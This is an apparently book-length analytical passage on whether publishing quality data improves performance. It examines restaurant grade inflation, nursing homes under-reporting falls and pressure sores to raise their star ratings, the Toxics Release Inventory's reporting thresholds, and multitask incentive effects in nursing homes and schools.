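Once a grade affects a restaurant's income, inspectors may hesitate to give a bad one. In Los Angeles, the distribution of scores was smooth before grade cards, but afterwards a large spike appeared at 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Owners may have done just enough work to reach 90, but Jin and Leslie thought it more plausible that inspectors had overlooked a small violation at restaurants that would otherwise have scored 88 or 89.

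The cards also created new work for inspectors. A low grade could stay in a window for months after the owner had fixed the problem, so the county began letting owners pay $161 for a new inspection up to once a year.

Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, with a focus on San Diego and New York. He found grade inflation in San Diego, which has graded restaurants since 1947. If most restaurants get an A, diners learn very little from the grade. In New York, the main problem was that a restaurant's grade depended heavily on which inspector visited. Ho also concluded that grading had distorted how New York used its enforcement resources.

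Inspectors can be inconsistent even when their findings aren't published. The Los Angeles Times' *The ABCs of restaurant grades* describes a study of 190 inspectors in Tennessee in the late 1990s, each of whom had done at least 100 inspections. One inspector's scores averaged 92 and another's averaged 69. Any difference in the kinds of restaurant they visited seems unlikely to explain a 23-point gap. Publication makes such inconsistency more harmful, because a restaurant given a harsh inspector loses customers as well as points.

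Leniency can also make an inspection less useful to the restaurant itself. An owner who gets 90 instead of 89 may never hear about the violation the inspector ignored. Average scores would then rise while kitchens stayed the same or got dirtier.

For this reason, the most reliable evidence of improvement comes from outcomes that inspectors do not record. Injuries fell at workplaces after OSHA's press releases and at mines after the new financial reports, although employers may have under-reported some injuries. Schools that narrowly failed their inspections improved their results in exams, which Ofsted does not mark. Food poisoning also fell after restaurants began posting grade cards, but the salmonella outbreak explains that fall at least as well as the cards do.

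## What happened when nursing homes supplied the data for their own star ratings?

An inspector may score a restaurant a point or two too high, but a business that reports on itself has a stronger reason to inflate its results. In December 2008 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the US federal agency that runs Medicare, began rating nursing homes from one to five stars. State inspectors supplied some of the data, and the homes supplied the rest.

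### How a home with three stars could get five

CMS's *Design for Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2009) sets out three separate ratings, each from one to five stars.

- Health inspections come from state inspectors, who arrive unannounced about once a year and stay for several days. They give the home points for each breach of federal rules, from 4 for an isolated breach that could cause harm to 175 for the most dangerous and widespread. CMS then ranks the homes in each state. The best 10 percent get five stars and the worst 20 percent get one.
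- Staffing means nursing hours per resident per day, adjusted for how much care the residents need. In 2009 these hours came from a form that the home filled in at inspection time and that covered only the previous two weeks.
- Quality measures included the share of residents with pressure sores, in pain or in physical restraints. There were ten of them in 2009, all calculated from assessments that the home's own staff made of each resident.

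CMS combined the three ratings as follows:

1. Start with the inspection stars.
2. Add a star if the staffing rating is four or five stars and higher than the inspection rating. Subtract a star if it is one.
3. Add a star if the quality rating is five stars. Subtract a star if it is one.

The result could not go below one star or above five.

Suppose inspectors give a home three stars. The home reports enough nursing hours for four staffing stars, so its overall rating rises to four. Its staff record few pressure sores and little pain, which earns five quality stars and raises the overall rating to five. If the home's figures had earned only one star for staffing and one for quality, its overall rating would have fallen to one.

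CMS let a home with one inspection star gain only one more star from self-reported data, because it did not want self-reports to outweigh serious problems that inspectors had found. But a home with three inspection stars could still get a higher overall rating than a home with four inspection stars and average self-reported figures.

### The case against the Californian homes

Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, looked for signs of inflated ratings at 1,219 nursing homes in California from 2009 to 2013. The homes had a possible financial motive. Those with three stars overall made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day, and those with five made $16.88. For a full home of average size, with 87 residents, the difference comes to about $200,000 a year. The stars may not have caused all of it, since a home with richer residents can afford more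 nurses and may also be more profitable.

Han and colleagues found that homes with more to gain were more likely to raise their rating through self-reports. This is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it sounds, because they calculated each home's potential gain entirely from its inspection stars. A home with five stars had nothing to gain and no room to rise, while a home with three had the most to gain and could rise by two stars. Some of the association could therefore appear even if every home reported honestly.

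The ratings also rose suspiciously fast. Brookings' *Misleading scores detected in the federal nursing home rating system* reports that the share of homes with five quality stars rose from 11 percent in 2009 to 33 percent in 2013, while the share with five stars overall rose from 11 to 25 percent. Inspection stars hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that the improvement existed only on paper. Inspection stars could not have risen across the board, because CMS gives five of them to the best 10 percent of homes however good or bad the rest are. This rule also prevents inspectors from pushing up the ratings by becoming more lenient with everyone, as they seem to have done with Los Angeles restaurants.

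A more useful check is whether the same homes did well on both kinds of rating, and they mostly did not. Within a given year, the correlation between inspection stars and either self-reported rating was only about 0.2, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation between self-reports and the next year's inspection stars was slightly negative. Some disagreement is natural, because inspectors look at kitchens and residents' rights as well as nursing. The inspection rating also drew on three years of visits, so it would not have fully reflected a home's recent improvement.

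Han and colleagues also compared the ratings with complaints made to California's health department. Homes with the same overall rating had different numbers of complaints depending on how many of their stars came from inspectors. Among homes with the same inspection rating, those that had gained stars through self-reports had about as many complaints as those that had not, except among homes with four inspection stars, where the two groups differed.

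The first of these results is partly a product of the scoring method, because CMS counts confirmed complaints against a home's inspection score. The second is harder to explain if the extra stars reflected better care, since better care would probably mean fewer complaints at most levels, although families may complain about things that the stars do not measure.

### What "likely inflator" means

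To estimate how many homes had inflated their figures, Han and colleagues first picked out a group they treated as honest. A home's record for a given year went into this group if self-reports had not raised its overall rating and it had fewer complaints than was typical for homes with similar self-reports. The researchers used the 1,345 records in this group to model how the overall rating depended on features such as size, ownership and financial incentive.

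They then calculated the highest rating this model would predict for each of the 3,033 suspect records. They called a home a likely inflator if its actual rating was higher. A strict limit flagged 184 records, or 6 percent, and a looser one flagged 379, or 12.5 percent. These percentages are shares of the suspect records, although Brookings describes them as shares of the homes in the study. The flagged records make up about 4 and 9 percent of all the records.

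These homes were labeled "likely" inflators only because their ratings were surprisingly high compared with those of homes that had gained nothing from their self-reports. Nobody caught them filing a false report, and a home with excellent staffing could be wrongly flagged. The test could also miss real inflators, since a home that exaggerated its staffing to avoid losing a star would have counted as honest if it had few complaints.

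The finding that large homes were especially likely to inflate their ratings is also doubtful. Han and colleagues counted complaints per home rather than per resident, which would have made it harder for a large home to be classed as honest.

The study gives good reasons to distrust the self-reported stars, but the figure of 6 to 12 percent is not a reliable estimate of how many homes cheated.

### What the hospital bills showed

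Hospital records provide much better evidence, because they can show that a home left out a specific resident's injury. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) compared Medicare's hospital records with the homes' own assessments at 13,179 nursing homes from 2011 to 2017. Homes must complete an assessment when a resident goes into hospital, and it must include any serious fall or pressure sore. The study counted only residents who returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital, so the home probably knew why they had been there.

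Nursing homes reported only 60 percent of the 98,669 falls that put someone in hospital with a major injury, and 68 percent of the 39,894 severe pressure sores. Underreporting was widespread. Of the homes with at least one such fall among their long-stay residents, about 70 percent reported less than 80 percent of those falls.

The table compares the homes that reported the fewest of their serious falls with those that reported the most.

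| | Reported under 50% of serious falls | Reported at least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of serious falls reported | 33% | 94% |
| Hospital stays for serious falls, per 100 long-stay residents | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Long-stay residents with a serious fall, according to the public website | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Average inspection stars | 2.69 | 2.84 |
| Average staffing stars | 2.98 | 3.21 |
| Average quality stars | 3.69 | 3.52 |

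Residents went to hospital after falls about equally often in both groups of nursing homes, but the homes that left most of these falls out of their data looked safer to the public. Those homes also had slightly higher star ratings for quality, even though they did slightly worse on inspections and staffing.

Some of the missing falls were probably careless omissions. In states where homes reported more of their serious falls, they tended to report fewer of their pressure sores, which would be unexpected if dishonest homes were hiding every kind of bad news. The data begin after the star ratings were introduced, so we cannot tell from them whether publication made reporting worse. The reason for the omissions matters little to someone choosing a home, though, because the rating is wrong whether the staff lied or forgot.

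### Did residents benefit from the stars?

People seem to have acted on the ratings, which suggests that the selection pathway works for nursing homes. A 2016 study by Werner and co-authors, cited by Han and colleagues, found that one-star homes lost 8 percent of their market share after the ratings came out, while five-star homes gained more than 6 percent.

Whether the residents got better care depends on which homes they left and which they chose. Families who avoided one-star homes were probably right to do so. A home could get one star only by doing badly in inspections or by reporting poor figures about itself, and it had no reason to invent poor figures. Families who chose a five-star home could be less sure of good care, because up to two of its stars might depend on data the home reported itself.

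It is hard to tell whether the stars made homes improve. The rise in quality ratings does not show that they did, because a home can raise its rating by not reporting falls as well as by preventing them. It may also neglect care that the ratings don't measure. Hospital admissions would be a better test, but CMS introduced the ratings nationwide all at once, so researchers have no obvious comparison group.

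### Replacing the homes' own figures

CMS made its biggest change to the staffing rating in 2018, when it replaced the two-week form with payroll data. Homes now submit the hours each employee worked on every day of the year, so they can no longer earn a good rating by reporting high staffing for just two weeks. CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) describes two other uses of these records. CMS rates weekend staffing separately, and it measures turnover by identifying nurses who have not worked for 60 days, which avoids relying on the leaving dates that homes report.

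The homes still send in the payroll data themselves. If a home's turnover figures were missing or unusable, CMS based its staffing rating on the remaining measures, so a home that kept losing nurses could get a better rating by sending unusable data than accurate data. CMS announced that from April 2024 it would give the lowest possible turnover score to homes whose turnover data were missing or unusable.

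CMS also added five quality measures based on insurance claims, such as how often residents return to hospital. Homes cannot improve their scores on these by leaving out information, though they could still improve them by keeping a sick resident out of hospital. But in 2023 ten of the 15 quality measures still came from the homes' own assessments. These included serious falls and pressure sores, which hospital records had shown homes were under-reporting.

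### Audits and the schizophrenia loophole

CMS publishes the share of long-stay residents who receive antipsychotic drugs, which homes can misuse to sedate people. The measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, who may have a medical need for the drugs. A home can therefore improve its score by wrongly recording that a resident has schizophrenia.

In January 2023 CMS began to audit these diagnoses. A home with inaccurate records drops to one quality star for six months, which also lowers its overall rating by a star. If it admits the errors before the audit starts, it may get a lighter penalty. CMS also audits payroll data, and a home with large discrepancies gets one staffing star for three months. These temporary penalties may not deter a home that thinks an audit is unlikely.

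More than two years into the schizophrenia audits, CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) compared the old measure, based on the homes' own figures, with a new one that also uses insurance claims. The share of residents on antipsychotics was 14.64 percent on the old measure and 16.98 percent on the new one. Some of the difference arises because the old measure covered only seven days at a time, so not all of it is concealment. Still, claims can show prescriptions at every home, while audits cover only the homes CMS selects.

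Measures based on claims data can also contain errors. CMS introduced the new measure in January 2026 and corrected it in April because it had wrongly included some residents with schizophrenia, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide*, a notice from a nursing home trade association. CMS said the correction made little difference to the ratings.

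### Making self-reports count for less

Since July 2022 a home has needed five staffing stars, rather than four, to gain an extra star overall. The home in the earlier example would now get four stars overall. But under the 2023 rules, a home with five stars for both staffing and quality could still go from three inspection stars to five overall.

The inspection stars have changed less. Since July 2025 they have been based on the two latest regular inspections instead of three, with three-quarters of the weight on recent findings. CMS's *Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026) confirms that they still depend on a home's rank within its state. In August 2026 an inspection score of 30 points earned five stars in California and two in Kentucky. CMS ranks homes within states because inspectors are stricter in some states than in others.

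CMS also tries to stop quality stars from drifting upwards. Under a policy from 2019, it periodically raises the score that a home needs for each star by half the average recent improvement in homes' scores. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, reported that the latest increase was due in July 2026. These increases slow inflation but do not stop it, and a home that reports accurately and stays the same may lose a star if other homes exaggerate their improvement.

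Replacing the homes' figures with records kept by someone else looks like the most effective of these changes. It has exposed unreported falls and pressure sores, and probably unreported prescriptions, while reweighting only reduces how much a false report can raise a home's rating. The comparison is indirect because CMS introduced the changes at different times and for different measures. Audits are still necessary for facts that only the home records, such as who worked on a particular night. CMS could make those audits more efficient by using hospital claims to find the homes that leave out the most injuries.

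## Did publishing factories' toxic releases reduce pollution?

Since 1987, American factories have reported to the government how many pounds of each listed toxic chemical they release each year, and the government has published each plant's figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The inventory doesn't grade factories or limit their pollution, but reported releases fell by almost half in its first decade, and it became the best-known success story for public disclosure.

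### From Bhopal to a public database

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about 40 tonnes of a poisonous gas, which killed an estimated 2,000 people and injured 100,000. Soon afterwards another pesticide leak, in West Virginia, put 150 people in hospital. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which dealt mainly with preparing for chemical accidents.

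The inventory was a hasty compromise added to that law. According to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Toxic Releases to Reduce Pollution*, manufacturers lobbied successfully for a shorter list of chemicals and for keeping the amounts they used out of the reports. They also won the right to estimate their releases using methods they could change without notice.

Under the original rules, a plant had to report on a chemical if it met three conditions:

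- It was a manufacturing plant.
- It had the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees.
- It made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of the chemical that year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way, for instance as a cleaning solvent.

The report covers what the plant put into the air, water and ground, and what it sent elsewhere as waste. The plant can estimate these amounts instead of measuring them. For example, an engineer might take the weight of solvent the plant bought, subtract what is left and assume that the rest evaporated. Fung and O'Rourke report in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up* that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the inventory, inspected only about 3 percent of firms a year, and that up to a third of the plants covered by the rules didn't comply.

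The EPA first published figures on factories' toxic releases in June 1989. *Environmental Information Disclosure* (Beierle, 2003) reports that they showed 22,000 plants releasing around 6 billion pounds of listed chemicals. Reported releases fell by 45 percent between 1988 and 1995. The programme cost the EPA only about $23 million a year. An environmental manager at Dow Chemical said that disclosure had done more than all other legislation combined to make companies cut emissions voluntarily.

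### What would have happened anyway?

Nobody tracked toxic releases nationally before 1987, so researchers cannot check whether they were already falling. The law also applied to the whole country at once, which left no states without the inventory for comparison.

Fung and O'Rourke compared the inventory's chemicals with the main pollutants regulated under the Clean Air Act, such as carbon monoxide and sulphur oxides. Industrial emissions of those pollutants fell very little between 1988 and 1995, and some rose. This doesn't show that disclosure works better than regulation, because the Clean Air Act had already brought major improvements in its early years, and the easiest cuts may already have been made. Many of the pollutants it regulates also come from burning fuel, which a factory can't replace as easily as a solvent. Fung and O'Rourke acknowledge these differences, and add that state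 and local rules also covered many of the inventory's chemicals.

Some of the reported fall came from changes in reporting. For example, companies could reclassify on-site recycling as "in-process recovery", which lowered their reported figures but not their emissions. Changes at a few plants could also substantially affect the national total, because 50 of the 21,000 plants that reported in 1999 accounted for 31 percent of all releases.

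### How a plant can vanish from the data

The reporting thresholds depend on how much of a chemical a plant uses, but the inventory shows only how much it releases. Suppose a plant uses slightly less solvent than the year before:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent used | 10,500 pounds | 9,900 pounds |
| Solvent released into the air | 3,000 pounds | 2,830 pounds |
| Release shown in the inventory | 3,000 pounds | Nothing |

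The plant's releases fell by 6 percent, to 2,830 pounds. But because it now uses less than 10,000 pounds of the chemical, it no longer has to report, and anyone adding up the published figures will count its release as zero for every year it stays below that threshold.

Data from Massachusetts can be used to estimate how much this matters, because state law requires plants to report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. Lori Snyder (later Bennear) analysed these records in a paper for the EPA workshop proceedings *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). She found 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999 in which a plant reported on a chemical one year but not the next. The state's form included a question about the reason, which about a third of the plants answered. Two-thirds of those said they still used the chemical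 but had dropped below the reporting threshold.

Snyder used these answers to predict why the other plants had stopped reporting. For instance, a plant that had been just above the threshold was more likely to have fallen below it than one far above. She then recalculated the drop in releases under different assumptions about how much the missing plants were still releasing.

| Assumption about plants that dropped below the threshold | Fall in all releases, 1991–1999 | Fall in on-site releases, 1991–1999 |
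|---|---|---|
| They released nothing more (as the published totals imply) | 54% | 71% |
| Their releases kept shrinking at the average rate | 36% | 65% |
| Their releases never shrank again | 31% | 38% |

"All releases" includes waste sent elsewhere, some of it for recycling. In the worst case, which is an upper limit, the threshold accounts for 43 percent of the reported fall in all releases and 47 percent of the fall in on-site releases. Under the middle assumption, the shares are about a third and a tenth. When Snyder counted only the plants that had said they were below the threshold, the worst-case shares dropped to 15 and 17 percent.

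The assumption that releases never shrank is more plausible than it seems. Some plants fell below the reporting threshold and later rose above it again, and on average they reported slightly larger releases when they resumed reporting than when they had stopped. But plants that hover around the threshold may differ from those that stop reporting for good.

Snyder warned against applying her estimates to the whole country. Massachusetts plants released about 23,000 pounds each on average, compared with 166,000 elsewhere. A plant that releases hundreds of thousands of pounds of a chemical is usually far above a 10,000-pound threshold, so the problem may well be smaller nationally. But the federal thresholds are looser than the state's, which lets more plants drop out.

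Changes to the reporting rules can also make releases appear to rise. In 2001 the EPA lowered the threshold for lead from 25,000 pounds to 100. Dudley (2004) notes in *It Is Time to Reevaluate the Toxic Release Inventory* that this greatly increased the number of plants reporting. Any resulting rise in reported lead would have come from releases the inventory had previously missed.

### Did oil refineries really get cleaner?

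In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui (2005) examined why toxic releases from oil refineries fell. Refineries are a useful case because crude oil makes up over 90 percent of their inputs, so they can't easily replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one.

Between 1988 and 1995, refineries' reported releases into the air fell by about 40 percent. Releases into water rose by 54 percent, but from a much lower level, so the increase offset only a small part of the fall. Refinery output rose, so lower production does not explain the fall. Refineries also used more of three major groups of toxic materials between 1987 and 1992 while reporting smaller releases of them.

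These results still rely on the refineries' own estimates of their releases. But Bui also found that cleaner refineries were slightly less productive, as would be expected if they were spending money to cut pollution rather than only changing their reporting. The fall at refineries was therefore probably at least partly real, but this doesn't explain why it happened.

### Did investors force companies to clean up?

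One popular explanation is that investors sold shares in companies that reported high releases. They might have expected these companies to face lawsuits, fines or clean-up costs, and a company whose share price fell would have a reason to reduce its releases.

Hamilton (1995) and Konar and Cohen (1997) used event studies, which compare a company's share price on the day of some news with the price predicted from the rest of the market. Both found that companies in the inventory lost value on the day the EPA published the figures. *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2011) cites Konar and Cohen's paper, among others, as evidence that disclosure led companies to improve.

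Khanna and colleagues (1998) followed chemical companies over repeated publications of the release data. According to Bui's summary, companies whose shares fell went on to reduce their on-site releases. They also sent more waste to other sites, as did companies whose shares rose, so some of the on-site reduction may have come from moving waste elsewhere.

Bui found a flaw in the share-price evidence. The EPA publishes every company's figures on the same day, so other events that day can move many share prices together. In 1990, for example, the figures came out on the day OPEC announced an oil price increase, and refiners' shares rose. Treating 50 oil companies as 50 independent pieces of evidence therefore makes the result look far more certain than it is.

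When the first figures appeared in June 1989, shares in the oil companies that had reported releases fell by 0.7 percent more than expected, but this was not reliably different from the change at oil companies that had reported none. Bui then treated the reporting companies as a single portfolio and looked at the five trading days around each of ten publication dates. The portfolio's return was unusually high on two of the 50 days and unusually low on two others. Chance alone would produce two or three unusual days.

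This removes most of the evidence that investors pressured refiners. Shareholders in other industries may still have reacted to the figures, because oil companies' share prices depend so heavily on the price of oil that a small reaction could easily go unnoticed. But the earlier studies have the same flaw, so their results are less certain than they appear.

In 1995 the EPA added 243 chemicals to the list, and Doshi and colleagues tracked releases of these chemicals at about 38,000 plants until 2000. On the study's logarithmic scale, releases rose nearly twice as fast at plants owned by publicly traded companies as at privately owned ones. If share prices were the main pressure, the publicly traded companies' plants should have done better.

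Doshi and colleagues suggest that managers of listed companies may avoid investments that take a long time to pay off. Whatever the reason, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors were the main cause of the clean-up.

### Which plants did best?

In Doshi and colleagues' study, releases also rose about 40 percent more slowly at plants in the same city as their company's headquarters than at other plants. Executives may care more about pollution when their neighbours can read about it, which would fit the role that embarrassment seemed to play at Wisconsin's hospitals. But companies may also find it easier to send engineers and expertise to plants near headquarters.

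The patterns for private ownership and nearness to headquarters both held when the researchers looked only at releases into the air and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is to breathe. Larger plants did better than smaller ones on total pounds but not reliably better on the weighted measure. (The 2011 draft states in places that larger plants did worse, but its estimates show the opposite.) Larger plants may have cut the pounds that newspapers count and paid less attention to the danger.

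"Better" here means only that reported releases rose more slowly. Reported releases of the new chemicals rose on average at every type of plant in the study, which does not fit well with the claim that disclosure reduces pollution. Some of the rise may have come from plants crossing a reporting threshold for the first time. The study also has no data on these chemicals from before 1995, so it can show which plants responded differently from others, but not whether disclosure reduced releases overall.

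### Were regulators the real cause?

Bui thinks the inventory most likely reduced refineries' pollution through state and local governments. Some states used its figures to set numerical targets for reducing toxic releases. Others added reporting, advice, education or grants but set no targets, and the rest added nothing.

Refineries in states with targets became much cleaner once the targets were in place. After adjustment for starting levels, they released 10 to 14 pounds a year less than other refineries for each barrel of oil they could process per day. A reduction this large was possible only because they had started at about 53 pounds, while the average across all refineries and years was under 9. They therefore had more room to improve, and the adjustment may not have removed all of that advantage. Refineries in states that added reporting and support without targets did no better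 than those in states that added nothing. At least for refineries, more information seems to have achieved little unless a government set a goal.

Ordinary air-pollution rules also seem to have reduced toxic releases. Counties that fail national air-quality standards face stricter rules on pollutants such as sulphur dioxide. Refineries in those counties released about 2.6 pounds less of the inventory's toxic chemicals per barrel of daily capacity. Equipment that a refinery installs to meet one rule can apparently remove other chemicals as well. The Clean Air Act became stricter in 1990, while the inventory was gaining its reputation, so part of the fall credited to disclosure is probably due to regulation.

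Surveys give mixed evidence on whether public disclosure motivated companies to cut pollution. In one survey from the early 1990s, plants most often gave employee health and compliance with regulations as their reasons for reducing releases. In another, over half of corporate leaders said that pressure from community activists had affected their companies.

In another paper from the EPA workshop, Kraft, Abel and Stephan looked at 11,353 plants between 1991 and 1997 to see why releases fell more widely in some states than in others. The best predictor was how many people in a state belonged to conservation groups. States that did more to support citizens' right to know also had a larger share of plants reducing their releases, though this link was weaker when the researchers compared the number of plants cutting releases with the number increasing them. Conservation groups may have used the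 figures to pressure factories, but states with many members probably also elect governments that regulate pollution more strictly.

If the figures reduced pollution mainly through regulators, it is less clear that they needed to be public, because a state could have set the same targets using confidential reports. Publication may still have helped by prompting voters and journalists to demand targets, but none of these studies compares states where the figures were public with states where only regulators saw them.

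### What remains of the success claim

The reported fall of almost half is too large to be explained by accounting alone. On-site releases in Massachusetts still fell by 38 percent under Snyder's worst-case assumption, and the refineries' fall seems to have been partly real. But nobody has shown that publication caused most of the fall, and the weight of releases doesn't measure their harm. A factory can report lower releases by replacing a large amount of a mild chemical with a small amount of a very dangerous one. Dudley, a critic of the programme, points out that in 1999 the EPA considered reporting dioxins, a highly toxic group of chemicals, by risk but kept to weight, while admitting that weight would not let communities judge the danger.

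Attempts to repeat the inventory's success also went badly. Beierle examined three later American disclosure schemes, including one that made plants describe their worst possible chemical accident. Fears of terrorism led Congress to restrict access to those descriptions, and another scheme never went ahead. The three schemes were therefore a poor test of full disclosure, but even when information reached the public, it did not always bring the expected benefits.

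During the 1990s the EPA expanded the inventory to cover power plants, mines and several other industries, and by 2011 it listed 593 chemicals and 30 chemical categories. In 2006 the George W. Bush administration proposed excusing nearly 4,000 companies from detailed reporting and suggested collecting reports only every other year. The figures already took more than a year to reach the public. The Transparency Policy Project notes that the public did not see plants' 2004 releases until April 2006.

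## Does quality that is not published get worse?

A factory can cut the pounds of chemicals it has to report without making its emissions any less dangerous. England's ambulance services reached the most urgent calls faster under the star ratings, but fewer services met the target for less serious calls. If organisations improve their published results by neglecting other work, higher scores may hide a decline in the quality of that work.

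Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this should happen. They wrote about pay, and one of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests covered. Much the same reasoning applies to publication, because a good published score can bring an organisation customers and a better reputation.

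### A small model of divided effort

Suppose the staff of a nursing home divide their effort between preventing pressure sores, which the government publishes, and keeping residents company, which it doesn't. Call these efforts t₁ and t₂. Staff get satisfaction worth b from each unit of either kind, and publication adds a reward, a, for each unit of the published kind. In a simplified version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the effort costs the staff:

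cost = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k × t₁ × t₂

The number k measures how much harder doing one kind of work makes the other. If k is 1, the formula becomes ½(t₁ + t₂)², which depends only on the total time, so an extra hour on one task takes an hour from the other. If k is negative, the two kinds of work help each other, as when a nurse who turns a resident to prevent sores also stops to chat. Economists call tasks with a negative k complements and tasks with a positive k substitutes.

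Staff increase each kind of effort until another unit costs them as much as it brings:

t₁ + k × t₂ = b + a

t₂ + k × t₁ = b

When k is between −1 and 1 and staff do some of both, the solution for unpublished care is:

t₂ = b ÷ (1 + k) − a × k ÷ (1 − k²)

Publication therefore reduces unpublished care if k is positive and increases it if k is negative. In the table, b is 12 and a is 3.

| | Published care, before and after publication | Unpublished care, before and after publication |
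|---|---|---|
| Only total effort matters (k = 1) | 6 → 15 | 6 → 0 |
| Partial substitutes (k = ½) | 8 → 12 | 8 → 6 |
| Independent (k = 0) | 12 → 15 | 12 → 12 |
| Complements (k = −½) | 24 → 28 | 24 → 26 |

In the top row, staff work harder after publication, but nobody keeps the residents company. Before publication, staff were willing to do 12 units of work and didn't mind how they divided it, so a manager could ask for an even split. Even a small reward for one task makes them prefer that task.

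The model also implies that the best reward is smaller than the value of the published care itself. Suppose a unit of published care is worth 10 to residents, a unit of unpublished care is worth 15, and k is ½. Each extra unit of published care displaces half a unit of unpublished care, so its net value is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, and the reward should also be 2.5. If unpublished care were worth more than 20 a unit, it would be better to offer no reward. This holds even if the published measure is perfectly accurate.

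In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues found the predicted trade-off in an experiment in Chinese factories. They offered workers a bonus for the quantity they produced, and data on 126 workers showed that quality suffered. But a cash bonus is a more direct incentive than a published score, and a nursing home has more ways to respond than a factory worker does.

### What nursing homes did in 2002

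CMS began to publish comparable measures of nursing home residents' health six years before it introduced star ratings. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that homes' scores on these measures then improved, while aspects of quality that the measures left out got worse. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into quality, which suggests that they shifted effort between aspects of quality rather than saving money. Demand for places also became sensitive to the published measures, so homes had a reason to concentrate on them.

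Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, a companion paper on the same policy, uses the policy's staggered introduction to isolate the effect of publication. CMS started in April 2002 with six states (Colorado, Florida, Maryland, Ohio, Rhode Island and Washington) and went nationwide in November. Because inspectors visit homes at different times of year, Lu could use difference-in-differences, comparing the change between homes inspected before and after April in the six states with the same change in states where publication had not begun. The sample of 5,434 homes excluded states that already had their own report cards.

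Lu measured unpublished quality by inspectors' citations. Inspectors check about 190 aspects of a home and issue a citation for each one that falls below the minimum standard. Consumers could already look up these citations but found them hard to compare, so "unpublished" here means less visible. The estimates below are for profit-making homes. The response of nonprofit homes was not detectably different.

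| | Did the new measures cover it? | Estimated effect of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with bladder or bowel problems | Yes | −1.0 percentage point |
| Residents confined to bed | Yes | −1.0 point (borderline) |
| Three other measures, including help with daily activities | Yes | −0.1 to −2.3 points (could be chance) |
| Citations for other aspects of clinical care | No | about 0 |
| Citations for quality of life and administration | No | +1.0 per inspection, on an average of 4.5 |

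This is close to what the model predicts if k varies from task to task. Lu suggests that work on the published measures helped some clinical care but took staff time from other clinical care, so the effects cancelled out. Quality of life and administration had less in common with the published measures and mostly lost staff time.

The size of that loss is doubtful. In the raw data, citations for quality of life and administration rose from 4.64 to 4.88 per inspection at profit-making homes in the six states and fell from 4.69 to 4.62 elsewhere. The gap between these two changes is 0.31, less than a third of the statistically adjusted estimate. The data also end in September 2002, five months after publication began, so they cannot show whether homes later found a better balance.

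On the other hand, homes supplied the data for the published measures but did not write their own citations, so some of the improvement in the published measures may reflect changes in reporting rather than better care. Lu also points out that moving effort towards the published measures need not make residents worse off overall, because those measures may cover what matters most to their health.

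### Good homes improved on both

Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009) studied the same policy and found more mixed results. Homes that scored well on the published measures tended to improve on unpublished ones too, while those that scored badly improved significantly less or got worse. The number of professional nurses per resident fell nationally, but it consistently fell less in high-scoring homes.

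Part of the disagreement with Lu probably comes from what each study counted as unpublished. Werner and her co-authors looked at clinical care, where Lu found no deterioration either. The extra citations Lu found were for things like residents' quality of life, which better clinical routines may do little to improve.

Homes also differ in how easily they can improve all kinds of care at once. A home with enough nurses can work on pressure sores without taking anyone away from other residents, but a short-staffed home may not be able to. Average quality across all homes could therefore rise or fall, depending on how many were short-staffed. This explanation would fit the staffing figures, but that does not prove that publication widened the gap between homes, because well-run homes might have improved more than others on every kind of care without it.

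### Pupils near the pass mark

Schools can neglect some pupils as well as some subjects. If the published figure is the pass rate, a school cannot raise it by helping pupils who would pass anyway or pupils who would fail even with help.

*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) tested this in Chicago, which introduced a scheme based on pass rates in 1996 and came under a similar national law, No Child Left Behind, in 2002. After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. The evidence for the strongest pupils was mixed. The pass mark was harder to reach in some year groups than in others, and Neal and Schanzenbach concluded that officials' choice of pass mark determined which pupils got teachers' time.

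Neal and Schanzenbach mainly used test scores, not records of how teachers spent their time, but accounts from classrooms support the interpretation. They quote a press report in which one teacher recalled, "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The weakest pupils' scores did not rise, but the study does not show that they fell. No Child Left Behind also threatened schools with sanctions, so the effect cannot be attributed to publicity alone.

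England's league tables created the same incentive at the border between grades C and D. It is less clear how strongly schools responded. The comparison with Wales showed little sign that English schools had concentrated on borderline pupils, but after schools narrowly failed an Ofsted inspection, their weakest pupils improved little.

*Aiming for Efficiency Rather than Proficiency* (Neal, 2010) discusses what might replace counts of pupils who pass. In 2016, England changed its main measure to Progress 8, which compares each pupil's results in eight qualifications with the average for pupils who had similar test scores at the end of primary school. English and maths count double. A school's score is the average of these differences, so raising a weak pupil's grade improves the score, as does raising a grade at the old C/D border.

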